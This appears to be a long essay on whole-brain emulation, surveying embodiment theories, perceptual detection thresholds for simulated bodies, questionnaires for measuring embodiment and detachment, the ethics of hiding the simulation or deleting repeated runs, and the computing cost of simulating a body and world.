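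The philosopher Andy Clark rejects the argument at an earlier step. According to Hanna's *Minding the Body*, he thinks the brain's own mechanisms make up consciousness, while the body and the world only support and trigger it. One of his reasons is that consciousness may require very fast processing, and the body lets only slower changes through. If he is right, the body simulator has to deliver suitable signals on time, but nothing alive has to produce them. A limited set of plausible signals wouldn't be enough if Thompson and Cosmelli are right, and engineers would need a body that really regulates itself. Their argument therefore gives even someone who doubts its claim about life a reason to build a better body simulator.

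Cappuccio (2017), in *Mind-upload. The ultimate challenge to the embodied mind theory*, argues that embodied theories conflict with uploading over what makes something the same mind. Embodied theories imply that which mind something is depends on the details of its physical make-up, while uploading assumes that the same mind can move from one physical thing to another. On his account, whether a machine could be conscious is secondary to this conflict, and whether a mind is a kind of computation is irrelevant to it. A better simulated body can't resolve the conflict, because it would still be a different physical thing.

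But Cappuccio also asks whether embodied theories can refute the assumption behind uploading. A living body replaces much of its material over the years, so those theories need to explain which physical details a person can lose and remain the same person. This dispute is about whether the emulated person would be the original. Even if they were someone new, we could still ask whether they thought, felt and behaved within the original's usual range.

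### What a failed replication can show

The replications weaken the case that small bodily cues steer adult thought, and studies of people born without arms weaken the case that understanding an action requires silently performing it. Neither shows that an adult brain could do without a body.

These experiments compared two states of a complete body, such as holding a pen with the teeth and holding it with the lips. Even if people reasoned equally well in both states, that wouldn't show that they could reason without a body.

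People born without arms still feel and move the rest of their bodies, and many use their feet as other people use their hands. Ian Waterman's condition is closer to what an emulated person with a bad body simulator would face, but even he kept several senses and a working heart.

The surviving effects don't prove the opposite either. If a smile adds 0.3 standard deviations of happiness, it doesn't follow that someone without a face would be unhappy, let alone unable to think. To decide the matter, an experiment would have to remove bodily signals from an adult brain one after another, including those from the heart and lungs, while leaving its blood supply and arousal system alone, and no one could do this safely to a living person.

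## Would an emulated person notice a crude simulation?

For decades, researchers have degraded what people see and feel and recorded when the people notice, mostly to find out how much a display can leave out. The results are useful, but they come from brief tests, and a flaw that someone notices may not harm them.

### How researchers measure a threshold

If researchers ask whether a flaw is present, cautious people say no whenever they are unsure. Most experiments therefore make people choose between two answers, even when they can't tell. Someone who notices nothing will guess right half the time. The usual detection threshold is the size of flaw at which people answer correctly 75% of the time, midway between guessing and a perfect score.

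Robb, Kohm and Porter, in *Experience Matters*, lent headsets to 20 newcomers for four weeks. In a weekly test, participants turned through 150 degrees twice, and in one of the turns the virtual room rotated too far or not far enough. The rotation gain, g, is the virtual turn divided by the real one, so at g = 1.1 the view swings 10% too far. Robb and colleagues fitted a curve to the answers of the 15 people who kept up the test:

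P(g) = 1 / (1 + e^(−s(g − m)))

Here P is the chance that a person judges the altered view to have turned too far, m is the gain at which people give either answer equally often, and s is the steepness of the curve. In the first week, m was 1.022 and s was 5.016. For a view that turned 10% too far (g = 1.1), s(g − m) was 5.016 × 0.078 = 0.39, so P was about 60%. By the fourth week, m was 0.995 and s was 11.649, and P was about 77% for the same error.

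Some of those correct answers were lucky guesses. If people either notice the error or guess, the share who notice is 2P − 1, where P is the share of correct answers. That is about a fifth in the first week and a little over half in the fourth. People turn round all day, and if each turn gave an independent one-in-five chance of noticing, someone would have an 89% chance of noticing within ten turns (1 − 0.8¹⁰). People usually miss a flaw below the threshold on a single occasion, but an emulated person could still notice it over thousands of occasions.

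However, Robb's participants could compare the altered turn with a normal one. An emulated person whose view always swung 10% too far could compare it only with their memory of how turning used to look.

### Detail, delay and colour

Ashraf, Chapiro and Mantiuk (2024), in *Resolution limit of the eye*, measured the finest detail people can see by sliding a screen towards and away from 18 viewers. At the centre of gaze, the average limit was 94 pixels per degree of view for black and white, 89 for red and green, and 53 for yellow and violet. Some individuals reached 120. The usual standard for good eyesight implies only 60, and few headsets come close to that, according to Road to VR's *Cambridge & Meta Study Raises the Bar for 'Retinal Resolution' in XR*. Ten degrees away from the centre of gaze, the limit for black and white was less than half as high, and the limits for colour fell to about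 a fifth of their central values.

A simulated world would need fine detail wherever the emulated person looked, including the weave of a sleeve held close to the face.

Estimates for delay vary more. Regan and colleagues built a display in 1999 that lagged behind head movements by only 0.2 milliseconds, then added delay until their 12 participants noticed it, at thresholds between 5 and 25 milliseconds. *Perceptual sensitivity to head tracking latency in virtual environments* (Mania, Adelstein and colleagues, 2004) reports a threshold of about 15 milliseconds or less for trained observers, however complex the scene. But Allison and colleagues got 180 to 320 milliseconds when they asked whether the world seemed unstable, and Adelstein (2003) notes that the threshold fell as people turned their heads faster.

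*Perceptual Requirements for Low-Latency Head-Mounted Displays* (Penner, D'Angelo and colleagues, 2026) notes that Allison's equipment already had a delay of 120 milliseconds before the researchers added any, and that a forced-choice test would probably have given lower figures. It puts the delay at 30 to 60 milliseconds in most current headsets and as little as 12 in Apple's Vision Pro. Engineers could avoid this delay in an emulation by pausing the brain model until the next picture was ready. The person would then experience no delay unless they were dealing with something outside the simulation.

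People can miss the loss of colour from most of their view. In *The limits of color awareness during active, real-world vision* (Cohen, Botch and Robertson, 2020), 160 people looked around real scenes, such as an orchestra rehearsal, in a headset that tracked their eyes. During the last scene, the colour drained away everywhere except in a circle around the point where they were looking. When the circle had a radius of 10 degrees, covering less than 5% of the visual field, 30% of people noticed nothing, and this rose to 83% with a radius of 32.5 degrees. Yet once the researchers told them about the change and showed it again, all of them could see it clearly.

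### Turning, walking and touching

Redirected walking lets people explore a large virtual space inside a small room. The software rotates or stretches the view slightly as they walk, and they adjust their steps without realising it. In *Estimation of Detection Thresholds for Redirected Walking Techniques*, Steinicke, Bruder and colleagues (2010) measured how large a mismatch people fail to notice. People couldn't reliably detect it when they physically turned up to 49% more or 20% less than the view did, or when the virtual distance was up to 14% shorter or 26% longer than the distance they walked. They could also walk along a circle with a radius of 22 metres and believe they were going straight.

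The technique works because sight often overrides the inner ear and the muscles when the senses disagree. By itself, though, the inner ear is sensitive enough that people on a rotating chair in darkness can tell which way they are turning at roughly one degree per second. Its signal fades during a long, steady spin, so people feel they have stopped. A body simulator that always gave the brain the head's true rotation would therefore be too accurate, and the person might keep feeling a spin after the sensation would have faded in their biological body.

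Fingertips are most sensitive to vibrations of around 250 cycles per second, and can detect movements well under a thousandth of a millimetre at that rate. A simulator needs at least 500 updates per second to represent such a vibration, which helps explain why Sandberg and Bostrom asked for a thousand or more. People usually start to notice a lag between seeing a contact and feeling it at some tens of milliseconds. That is much shorter than the 300-millisecond lag that breaks the rubber hand illusion, so an emulated person could feel that a hand was their own while noticing that its sensations arrived slightly late.

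### Where the roadmap's 3% and 20% came from

Sandberg and Bostrom wrote that people accept changes of 20% in the length of objects they aren't watching closely, and 3% when they are watching closely. These figures come from *Obscuring Length Changes During Animated Motion*, in which Harrison, Rensink and van de Panne showed participants a simple drawing of a jointed arm. Participants could detect a change of 2.7% when they knew what kind of change to expect, and 5.6% when the trials were less predictable. When they also had to count how often the hand reversed direction, the threshold rose to 6.9% for an arm that slowly grew and 19.7% for one that slowly shrank. Counting the movements of a separate dot raised the threshold for shrinking to 23.3%.

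The 20% figure applies to somebody else's arm shrinking over four seconds while the viewer is busy. It doesn't show that a person would accept a table, or their own arm, that was permanently a fifth too short. They would reach for things with their own arm every day, and they would also sense its length through proprioception.

| Flaw | Roughly when people detect it | What current equipment achieves |
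|---|---|---|
| Coarse picture | Below 94 pixels per degree, at the centre of gaze | Few headsets come close to 60 |
| Picture lags behind the head | 5 to 25 milliseconds | 12 to 60 milliseconds |
| Grey edges of vision | When colour stops 37.5 degrees from the centre of gaze, if they are looking for it | Colour across the whole display |
| View turns too far | 24% in the first week, 10% in the fourth | Little error unless programmers add it |
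| Straight path that really curves | A circle of 22 metres' radius | Little error unless programmers add it |
| Vibration at the fingertip | Well under a thousandth of a millimetre | Hand controllers that buzz as a whole |
| Limb changes length | 3% when watching for it, up to 23% when busy | Software can keep lengths fixed |

### Displays that pass for reality

Some engineers want displays to pass a visual Turing test, similar to the one McGuigan proposed for computer graphics. In 2021 Fangcheng Zhong and colleagues built a bench-mounted display that reproduced a small object with accurate colour, brightness and depth, and let people compare the image with the real object. They estimated that participants could detect a difference 44% of the time. In 2025 Meta demonstrated a prototype headset, Tiramisu, with 90 pixels per degree. That nearly matches the average limit of the eye, but the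 picture was only 33 degrees wide.

Penner and colleagues used a live view of the real world instead. Their headset, Camsicle, uses mirrors to give its cameras the same viewpoint as the wearer's eyes, and displays the image only 2 milliseconds late. Because it uses no computer graphics, we can't learn from it whether a renderer could do as well.

These attempts make it plausible that software could eventually fool the eyes for a while. But their viewers, like those in McGuigan's test, have much less time to find faults than an emulated person would.

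### Missing large flaws and finding small ones

What people notice depends heavily on attention. Viewers who are following one group of moving people can miss someone in a gorilla suit walking through the middle of the scene. In change blindness, people fail to see a large change in a picture even when it happens repeatedly and they know that something is changing. Cohen and colleagues also tested 20 people who were watching for the loss of colour. These participants typically noticed it when the coloured circle shrank below about 37.5 degrees, whereas almost everyone in the first experiment who had a circle of 32.5 degrees had missed it.

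People may be more likely to notice a crude simulation of a place they know. Zivsak, Mynick and colleagues (2026), in *Predictive scene memory enhances peripheral color awareness during active vision*, had people study several scenes, then turn their heads towards a view that had lost the colour in its outer part. Two of the six people who had just seen a neighbouring part of the same scene noticed, compared with none of the six who had seen a blank grey image. With groups this small, the result is only a hint. If it holds up, an emulated person's own home would be the hardest place to simulate convincingly, and they might find fewer faults in a town they had never visited.

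Published detection thresholds can therefore be too low for ordinary life. *Revisited Threshold Detection in Redirection Techniques* (Lutfallah, Buciunas and Kunz, 2024) notes that some redirection thresholds come from people who knew about the manipulation and had nothing absorbing to do. But the first emulated people would also know about the manipulation, and many would be curious enough to look for it.

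People can become much more sensitive to delays by deliberately testing for them. In *Latency perception* (2020), the virtual-reality engineer Steven LaValle says that in 2012 he could detect delays down to about 40 milliseconds. After two years of debugging headsets, he could detect 2 milliseconds by staring at a virtual door frame and shaking his head slightly, about twice a second. He doesn't present this as a scientific result, but it shows what a motivated person with plenty of time might learn to detect.

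Ordinary use can also make some flaws easier to detect. Robb's participants averaged only 17 hours in the headset over the four weeks, and nobody told them whether their answers were right, yet the smallest excess rotation they could detect fell from 24% to just under 10%. But a companion study by Kohm, Porter and Robb, *Sensitivity to Hand Offsets and Related Behavior in Virtual Environments Over Time*, found no evidence that four weeks of use made people better at noticing that their virtual hand was in the wrong place.

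Skilled actions expose errors that looking around doesn't. Penner and colleagues asked people wearing Camsicle to catch balls from a machine. They caught the most balls with a delay of 2 milliseconds and fewer as the delay increased, and they preferred 2 or 14 milliseconds to 23 or 29. In the second experiment, with 30 people, a person's detection threshold in a laboratory test didn't predict how much delay bothered them when catching.

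Touching one's own face and eating would probably be harder to simulate convincingly than catching a ball. When someone rubs their cheek, the hand feels the cheek, the cheek feels the hand, and signals from the muscles indicate where both should be. People have felt that combination many times a day since infancy. Chewing bread involves changing texture, saliva, smell, and a tongue sensitive enough to detect a single hair. An emulated person would touch their face and eat on their first morning, but no published threshold covers either activity.

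### What dreams show

Dreams are the most familiar case of people accepting a very poor world. Rooms change shape, dead relatives appear, and a page of text reads differently the second time, yet the dreamer rarely objects. In a lucid dream, the sleeper realises that they are dreaming, which can happen without the dream becoming any cruder. People who want lucid dreams practise checking, for example by reading a sentence twice to see whether it changes.

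A dream is a weak guide to how a simulated world would look, because the same brain produces both the scenery and the conviction that it is real. Dreams do show that a sense of reality depends partly on whether a person can question it. Parts of the frontal cortex involved in reasoning and self-monitoring are less active during REM sleep, when most vivid dreams occur. Sleepers also have poor access to memories that would help them recognize that they are dreaming.

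An emulated person who was fully awake would have both their judgement and their memories. Engineers could in principle keep the person in a dreamy state in which they questioned nothing, but the person would then no longer think as the original did. If an emulated researcher never wondered why the books on the shelf were blank, that would suggest their thinking was impaired, which would be a more serious problem than the blank books.

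### Sensing, inferring and being harmed

A person can know that they are in a simulation without sensing any flaw. They might remember signing the consent form, or wake up in a 30-year-old body after going to sleep at 80. They could also work it out by reasoning alone. If they know that nine emulated copies and the original will wake in rooms that look identical, then on the simplest way of counting, each of them should think it 90% likely that they are a copy. Better graphics would not change this probability.

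People can also notice that something is wrong and mistake the cause. Someone who didn't know they were an emulation might blame a flickering wall on their eyes or a migraine, while someone who did know might blame the software for a headache caused by worry.

Flaws can cause harm even when nobody notices them. LaValle reports that delay contributes to sickness in virtual reality even when users can't perceive it. The pattern of the delay can matter more than its size. Kinsella, Mattfeld and colleagues (2016), in *Frequency, not amplitude, of latency affects subjective sickness in a head-mounted display*, varied the delay in a headset either once every five seconds or once a second. Eighteen people withdrew early from the slower conditions and 7 from the faster ones.

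Researchers can miss the harm as well. Levulis, Rio and colleagues (2025) showed people a jittery picture in 90-minute sessions. A standard sickness questionnaire, given before and after each session, showed no significant difference between the jittery picture and a steady one. A significant difference appeared only in the ratings participants gave every ten minutes.

People can also notice a flaw without suffering from it. Robb's participants became much better at detecting false rotation but reported no more sickness in the fourth week than in the first. This is only moderately reassuring, since the five people left out of the analysis may have stopped because the test made them ill.

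People can also adapt to a simulation's distortions. In *Long-term Adaptation in VR*, Hypki, Anvari and colleagues had ten people walk along bent paths 200 times a day for nine days over two weeks. The participants came to walk in a curve when asked to walk straight without visual guidance, and still did so at the start of the next day's session. Their ability to detect the bend didn't consistently change. LaValle warns that people who adapt to a constant delay may find that the real world seems to move when they return to it. An emulated person wouldn't return, but might have the same trouble when engineers corrected a fault the person had grown used to.

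### Should anyone hide the simulation?

Noticing that a world is artificial is separate from being harmed by it, so an emulated person could probably be well in an obviously artificial world, provided it responded properly and they had company, something to do and a way to complain. People enjoy cartoons and video games without mistaking them for life, and many lucid dreamers enjoy their dreams more for knowing what they are. Knowing about a manipulation also doesn't always stop it from working. Hypki and colleagues cite a finding by Steinicke's group that people who knew about redirected walking, or were experts in it, detected it no better than people who didn't know about it.

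All these people could stop, go home or wake up. Someone who had to live in a cartoonish simulation permanently might come to resent it and grieve for the world they had lost. It would be reasonable for them to miss a real garden, and a more detailed simulated one might not help. That harm would come from knowing what they had lost, so it could be just as severe in a flawless simulation.

Hiding the simulation from the person to prevent that grief would take much more than good graphics. The person would remember agreeing to be scanned, so someone would have to remove that memory or invent a story about a successful operation. Removing the memory would alter the person the emulation was meant to preserve. A story would require friends to keep lying, and it would fail as soon as the person asked to visit a place nobody had modelled.

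The deceived person would also be worse off whenever something went wrong. Someone who knew they were in a simulation could report a flickering wall as a software fault, but the deceived person would have reason to fear for their sanity, and everyone they asked would say the wall looked fine. If they later discovered the truth, they would have good reason to doubt everything else they had heard, including any assurance that the engineers had fixed the problem.

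There is a better case for a short delay before telling the person that their body is simulated. Someone who wakes up confused may need an hour of calm first, just as a surgeon might wait for a patient to come round fully before describing what happened. The person could agree to this before the scan and choose who should tell them. Nobody should lie if they ask directly during the delay. Once informed, they will probably look harder for flaws and find more of them, which would help engineers repair the simulation.

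## How could anyone measure whether the simulated body is good enough?

An emulated person could report a flickering wall, but a poor body simulator might change their mood or sense of self without their noticing. Engineers would need to measure whether the person stays within the original person's usual range. Neuroscientists have tests for brain models, and psychologists have questionnaires for people in virtual bodies, but nobody designed either for an emulated human.

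### Benchmarks for brain models

*ZAPBench* (Lueckmann, Immer and colleagues, 2025) tests how well models forecast the brain activity of a zebrafish larva. The researchers recorded 71,721 of its neurons for about two hours under nine visual conditions, including flashes, drifting patterns and darkness. A model receives a few seconds or a few minutes of activity and predicts the next half minute. Its score is the mean absolute error, the average gap between predicted and recorded activity across all the neurons.

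A model could get a perfect score by reproducing the activity of a distressed fish. The larva's head was fixed in place and it could move only its tail, which it may have found stressful. The average can also hide faults in small groups of neurons. A group of 500 neurons that control stress hormones would make up only 0.7% of the total, so the model could get them badly wrong with little effect on its score.

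In 2023 Anthony Zador and colleagues proposed an embodied Turing test, which an artificial animal would pass if nobody could tell its behaviour from a living animal's. But a trained controller might pass without any brain model, as the virtual flies suggest. The test also covers only behaviour, and a person can behave normally while feeling numb.

Zanichelli and colleagues want brain models tested on embodied behaviour and responses to controlled disturbances, as well as on how well they predict activity. These tests would expose more faults in a model, but they would still compare it with measurements of the original, and no measurement can show how the original person would have felt in a body they never had.

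### Asking people about their virtual body

*Avatar Embodiment. A Standardized Questionnaire* (Peck and Gonzalez-Franco, 2021) analysed 443 completed questionnaires from nine experiments and cut 25 common questions to 16. People rate statements such as "I felt as if the virtual body was my body" from 1 to 7. The embodiment score is the average of four overlapping subscores for appearance, response, ownership and multi-sensory experience. In one experiment, people with a virtual body averaged 3.4 and people who saw no body averaged 2.1.

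This score could badly mislead engineers. An emulated person who had a perfect copy of their old body and felt entirely ordinary in it would give a 7 to the nine statements about owning, controlling and feeling things with the body. They would give a 1 to the other seven, which describe odd experiences such as feeling out of one's body or turning into an avatar. Their subscores would be 2.5, 4, 6 and 6, for a total of 4.6. Someone who agreed strongly with everything, including "I felt out of my body", would score 7. The questionnaire suits visitors who arrive with another body, because their odd feelings are evidence that the illusion is working.

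Peck and Gonzalez-Franco also dropped the statement "It felt as if the virtual body I saw was someone else", because responses to it were only weakly related to responses to the other statements. For an emulated person, it might be one of the most useful statements to include.

The questionnaire in *Construction of a Validated Virtual Embodiment Questionnaire* (Roth and Latoschik, 2019) would be easier to interpret. It has 12 statements, also rated from 1 to 7, and gives separate scores for ownership, agency and change in one's own body. The statements about change include "I felt like the weight of my own body had changed". The person in the perfect copy would score 7, 7 and 1. Roth and Latoschik developed the scale mostly with data from 196 people, and 49 of the 50 participants in their first experiment were students, so it may work less well for someone scanned at 80.

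Neither questionnaire gives a separate score for self-location, the feeling of being inside the body. *Stepping into the Right Shoes* (2024) added a third, shorter questionnaire partly for this reason.

Researchers could ask the original person the same questions before the scan. Fiedler and colleagues' participants rated ownership of their real bodies close to the maximum, so an emulated person who rated ownership of the simulated body at 5 would have lost some of the normal sense of ownership, even though 5 is a good score for an avatar.

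### Asking whether the place feels real

Presence questionnaires have a similar weakness. A common one, which Roth and Latoschik also used, asks how real the virtual world seemed and whether people had a sense of "being there". It also asks them to rate the statement "I was not aware of my real environment", which has no clear meaning for someone whose only environment is simulated.

Usoh and colleagues tested two such questionnaires in 2000. Ten people searched for a box in a real office, and ten others searched for it in a virtual copy. On one questionnaire, the groups' average scores didn't differ significantly. On the other, the real office scored only marginally higher. Groups of ten can easily miss a moderate difference, but a questionnaire that measures how strongly people feel they are in a real place should show a large difference between a real office and a virtual one. People may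 judge each place by what they expect of it. If so, an emulated person could give their simulated kitchen the same score the original person gave the real kitchen and still find it much less real.

An emulated person would have to fill in presence questionnaires from inside the simulation, but this seems to matter little. In *Using Presence Questionnaires*, Schwind, Knierim and colleagues (2019) had 36 people fill in three questionnaires either in virtual reality or after leaving it. Where people answered affected the spread of their answers but not the average scores.

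### Scales for detachment

The *Cambridge Depersonalization Scale* (Sierra and Berrios, 1996) measures the detachment that a poor simulated body might cause. It lists 29 experiences, such as "What I see looks 'flat' or 'lifeless'". People rate how often each one happened over the past six months, from 0 to 4, and how long it usually lasted, from 1 to 6. The maximum score is 10 for each experience and 290 in total.

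*The Cambridge Depersonalization Scale* (2000) reports that the scale distinguished 35 patients with depersonalization disorder from 42 with anxiety disorders or epilepsy. *Italian (cross cultural) adaptation and validation of the Cambridge Depersonalization Scale (CDS)* (Migliorini, Dell'Erba and colleagues, 2012) reports that the usual cut-off of 70 identified 75.7% of cases and correctly ruled out 87.2% of other people. But in that study's sample of 92 psychiatric patients, none of whom had the full disorder, a cut-off of 59 worked best for detecting symptoms. The right cut-off evidently depends on who is answering, and nobody has established one for emulated people.

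An emulated person could also reach 70 just by describing the software accurately. If the simulator had flat graphics, no smell, no taste, no hunger, poor touch, too little weight and hands of the wrong size, seven of the 29 statements would be true all the time. At 10 points each, they would total 70. Researchers would have to look at the remaining answers, such as whether the person still felt affection for their family.

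The six-month window is also a problem because, in the first months, the person's answers would mix memories of the biological body with experience of the new one. For quicker checks, researchers could use the Clinician-Administered Dissociative States Scale, which has 19 questions about the present moment, such as "Do things seem to be moving in slow motion?", each scored from 0 to 4. Answering them all takes time, and the effort can disturb a fleeting state.

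*Development and validation of a short-form (6-item) version* (Taujanskaite and Kamboj, 2026) describes a six-question version of the scale, developed by studying healthy people who had inhaled nitrous oxide. Scores on the short version correlate at 0.88 or more with scores on the full one. It is still unknown whether the short version works as well for detachment that isn't caused by a drug.

Researchers can also tailor a scale to one person. *Tracking Potentiating States of Dissociation* used statements from the Cambridge scale, reworded with its single participant until they matched that person's daily experience. A person to be emulated could help reword a scale in this way before the scan, though someone who had never felt unreal might struggle to choose the words.

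### Bodily and behavioural signs

Psychologists also use measures that don't depend on what people say about their feelings. In *Mirror-gazing-induced dissociation impairs self-reported and implicit sense of agency*, for example, participants rated their detachment three times and completed an indirect test of agency. Several such measures would work in an emulation only if the body simulator supplied the parts they depend on.

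| Measure | What it can indicate in a living person | What the simulator would need |
|---|---|---|
| Drift in felt hand position | Sight is overriding proprioception | Proprioception, and a gap between the seen and felt hand |
| Sweating when something threatens the body | Arousal | Sweat glands and the nerves that control them |
| Blinking at a sudden loud noise | Fear, which makes the blink stronger | Hearing and realistic eyelid muscles |
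| Reaction time | Alertness and attention | Delays of known length |

Sweating could not be used to measure fear if the simulator had no sweat glands, or if programmers had made the skin sweat whenever a knife appeared. It would be better to read the nerve signals that control the glands, which requires a model of the spinal cord as well as the brain. Reaction times are simpler. If the simulator added 40 milliseconds to every response, an alert person would look slow, but engineers could subtract the known delay.

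A good simulated body has no hidden second hand, so to measure drift, engineers would have to show the hand slightly away from where the person felt it, then ask the person to point to it with their eyes shut. This would test how the brain combines sight and proprioception, but not whether the person felt at home in the body on an ordinary day, when the two agreed.

Brain responses are another possible measure. Peck and Gonzalez-Franco cite experiments with the P300 and N400, changes in scalp voltage roughly 300 and 400 milliseconds after an event. People who felt more embodied had a stronger P300 when something threatened their avatar and a stronger N400 when they lost control of it. In an emulation, software could calculate these voltages from the activity of the model neurons. But researchers have checked these signals only in people with living bodies, and partly by comparing them with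 questionnaires. In an emulation without a normal heartbeat, the signal might change while the feeling stayed the same, or the reverse.

### Running the same morning again

An emulation would allow some experiments that psychologists can't do now. Researchers could record every model neuron, save the person's state, and restart it as often as they liked, with and without a change to one feature of the body. Both versions would wake with the same memories and the same briefing, so suggestion, which complicates the rubber hand illusion, couldn't favour either version unless the person noticed the change.

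The full record would be useful mainly for comparing one run with another. Zanichelli and colleagues note that no method has yet captured every spike from more than 90% of the neurons in any animal's brain, so there would be no equally detailed record of the biological original for comparison. Neural noise would make any two runs diverge, so researchers would need many runs to tell a real effect from chance.

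Suppose they want to know whether someone needs a heartbeat that speeds up and slows down with each breath. They save the person's state one morning and start 100 runs from it, 50 with the link between heart and lungs and 50 without. Each run gets different random noise in its neurons. After eight hours, the person in each run answers the six questions about detachment, which give a score from 0 to 24. The average is 3.0 with the link and 4.2 without it, and scores within each group have a standard deviation of 2.0. The standard error of the difference is

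2.0 × √(2/50) = 0.4,

so the difference of 1.2 has a 95% margin of error of about 0.8 either way. The numbers are invented, but a result like this would be good evidence that removing the link makes this person feel more detached.

It would be poor evidence about anyone else. Copies of one person share a temperament, a history and any errors in the scan. Suppose the true effect varies between people with a standard deviation of 1.5. If researchers test N people and run each of them n times in each body, the standard error for people in general is

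√(1.5²/N + 2 × 2.0²/(N × n)).

The table shows three ways of using 100 runs, assuming that each finds the same difference of 1.2.

| People | Runs per person in each body | Standard error | 95% range for the average effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50 | 1.55 | −1.8 to 4.2 |
| 10 | 5 | 0.62 | About 0 to 2.4 |
| 50 | 1 | 0.45 | 0.3 to 2.1 |

Even a million runs of one person would only reduce the standard error from 1.55 to 1.50. Researchers who emulated only one person also couldn't know how much the effect varied between people, so they couldn't calculate the range in the first row.

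If engineers only want to choose a body for one particular person, though, copies of that person are better test subjects than other people. The engineers should start the copies from states saved on several different mornings, because the person might react differently after a bad night's sleep.

### Reasons to doubt the answers

An emulated person would depend on the operators for everything, including being kept running. The person might claim to feel fine for fear that complaints would lead to a shutdown, or exaggerate a symptom to get it repaired sooner. Patients and prisoners have similar reasons to misreport how they feel, but the operators could also edit the emulated person, which doctors and guards can't do. An independent assessor would help only if the operators couldn't read the conversation, which is hard to guarantee when brain activity is fully recorded.

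Practice also distorts scores. The original person would take the memory and reasoning tests several times to establish a baseline, and the emulated person would remember taking them. If practice kept improving their scores, it could hide a slow decline. Restarting from a saved state avoids this problem in short experiments, because a test the emulated person hadn't seen when the state was saved is new to them in every run. Restarting can't help when the emulated person lives on for years, and apathy might take that long to appear.

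People's standards shift too. After a year in a numb body, someone might rate their sense of touch as normal because they had forgotten what it used to be like. By then, tests with right and wrong answers, such as judging whether one point or two is touching the skin, would be more trustworthy than ratings.

### Who has to live in the worse body?

If emulated people are conscious, the heartbeat experiment would put someone through 400 hours in the worse body. According to *A theory of neural emulators* (2024), highly precise models of biological neural networks would probably have conscious experiences, and the paper calls for better tests of whether they do. Until such tests exist, treating the runs as mere data would be reckless. A year-long test for apathy with the same design would take 100 years of somebody's life, 50 of them in the body researchers suspected was harmful.

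Some experimental designs would do less harm. Researchers could compare the current body only with improved ones, so that nobody was worse off than they would have been anyway. This would show which improvements help, but not how much engineers could safely leave out. To learn that, researchers could start with small reductions, check the results after every few runs, and stop as soon as the harm was clear, using a stricter standard of proof to allow for the repeated checks.

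The original person could consent before the scan, but the emulated person in each run would also need the right to stop it. A run that ended early would still provide useful data, because the time before the person asked to leave would measure how bad the simulated body was.

By the end of the day there would be 100 people, each with eight hours of memories that none of the others had. Some people would consider deleting 99 of them no worse than the amnesia that follows sedation, while others would consider it killing. The person might accept deletion when signing the form and reject it that evening. Researchers could instead pause and store every run, which would require only storage, and could then wake them later in a better body.

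## Could emulated researchers run on a minimal interface to save computing?

An employer might give emulated researchers a minimal body and environment to save money, since researchers mostly read, think and write. The software could provide only a stream of text, a bare room, or a head and a pair of hands, and the computing power saved could run more researchers. The incentive depends on how much computing power a body and environment need compared with the brain model, and on most estimates they need very little.

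### Who might want one

Hanson (2016), in *The Age of Em*, describes an economy run by copied emulations. So many copies compete for work that wages fall to within about a factor of four of the cost of renting the hardware. This would push employers to cut any expense they could, but Hanson doesn't expect them to save on surroundings. His emulated workers have virtual offices that aren't too distracting, and spend their leisure in places of great comfort and beauty. He accepts that a virtual world with no flaws visible on close inspection might take more computing than the brain, but he thinks worlds that take little computing would be enough for most purposes, since people are already comfortable in video games.

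Some AI safety proposals also involve copying trusted researchers and running them quickly around the time advanced AI arrives, when a few extra months of work might matter. *Digital People FAQ* imagines emulated people working for real companies through cameras, microphones and robot bodies. *Under what conditions would you upload* (2016) suggests that the first uploads probably won't get the rich artificial world people usually picture. Critics of the plan to copy researchers say an emulated researcher would need the illusion of a body and an understandable world to stay sane. Defenders answer that people who can't move or feel most of their body are still sane and able to communicate.

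*A formalization of indirect normativity* (Christiano, 2012) tries to specify a goal for an AI precisely. Roughly, the goal is whatever a particular hypothetical person with a computer would decide on after long reflection. Christiano didn't consider this an adequate solution to controlling AI. The proposal wasn't meant to save computing, but it is relevant here because the person's decision would be worth little if isolation had damaged their judgement.

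A text-only interface would also require simulating a small part of a body, because a brain can't take in or produce text directly. Reading requires eyes that move along the line, and typing requires fingers the person can feel. Engineers could instead decode the words the researcher intends to say from the emulated motor cortex, and send replies as sound to a simulated ear.

### What stripping the body would save

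Sandberg and Bostrom (2008) estimate that a detailed body and a convincing world would together need about 6 × 10¹⁴ FLOPS. They estimate the brain separately at each level of detail. Their least demanding human brain model groups neurons into 100 million populations. A more detailed one simulates the electrical spikes of individual neurons, and a third also divides each neuron into compartments with their own electrical state. Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues (2025) estimate in *State of Brain Emulation 2025*, the online summary of their report, that a human-scale model would need about 10¹⁹ FLOPS.

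If the brain model costs M and the body and world cost B, removing B lets the same hardware run 1 + B/M times as many people. The gain disappears if each of them does less work by a fraction

B / (M + B).

The last column of the table turns this fraction into time lost from a ten-hour working day.

| Brain model | Brain (FLOPS) | Body and world, as a share of the brain's cost | Lost work that would cancel the saving |
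|---|---|---|---|
| Populations of neurons, 2008 | 10¹⁵ | 60% | 3 hours 45 minutes |
| Spiking neurons, 2008 | 10¹⁸ | 0.06% | 22 seconds |
| Human-scale model, 2025 | 10¹⁹ | 0.006% | 2 seconds |
| Electrical compartments, 2008 | 10²² | 0.000006% | 2 thousandths of a second |

The second row may overstate how much computing a minimal interface would save. Sandberg and Bostrom assume 10¹⁵ connections, 10 operations per update and 1,000 updates a second. These multiply to 10¹⁹ operations a second, but their table gives 10¹⁸. With that corrected, the 2008 and 2025 figures agree. At this level of emulation, an employer who removed the simulated body would lose money if its absence distracted the person for three seconds a day.

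Memory requirements further weaken the case for a minimal interface. Zanichelli and colleagues identify memory and the speed of connections between chips as the main bottlenecks for emulating brains of mammalian size, ahead of raw processing. They estimate that a human-scale model needs 1 to 3 petabytes of memory. If a simulated body and world took up a terabyte, far more than a video game does, they would account for at most 0.1% of the total.

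Better software could reduce the computing the brain model needs, which would raise the body's share of the total. Many neurons fire only a few times a second, yet simple programs update every synapse thousands of times a second. Zanichelli and colleagues favour event-driven software, which updates a synapse only when a signal reaches it. If a brain has 170 trillion synapses, each receives one signal a second, and each update takes 100 operations, the synapses need 1.7 × 10¹⁶ FLOPS. The neurons still need constant updating, and 86 billion of them at 3.5 million operations a second each need 3 × 10¹⁷ FLOPS. The body and world would therefore still add only about 0.2%.

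Removing the simulated body saves a worthwhile amount of computing only if engineers compress the brain model to near 10¹⁵ FLOPS. In a 2020 report on the brain's computing power, Joseph Carlsmith judged it more likely than not that 10¹⁵ FLOPS is enough to match human performance at tasks. But copying a particular person is harder than matching human performance. A model with 100 million populations of neurons averages over hundreds of neurons at a time, and it isn't clear that an individual's memories would survive that.

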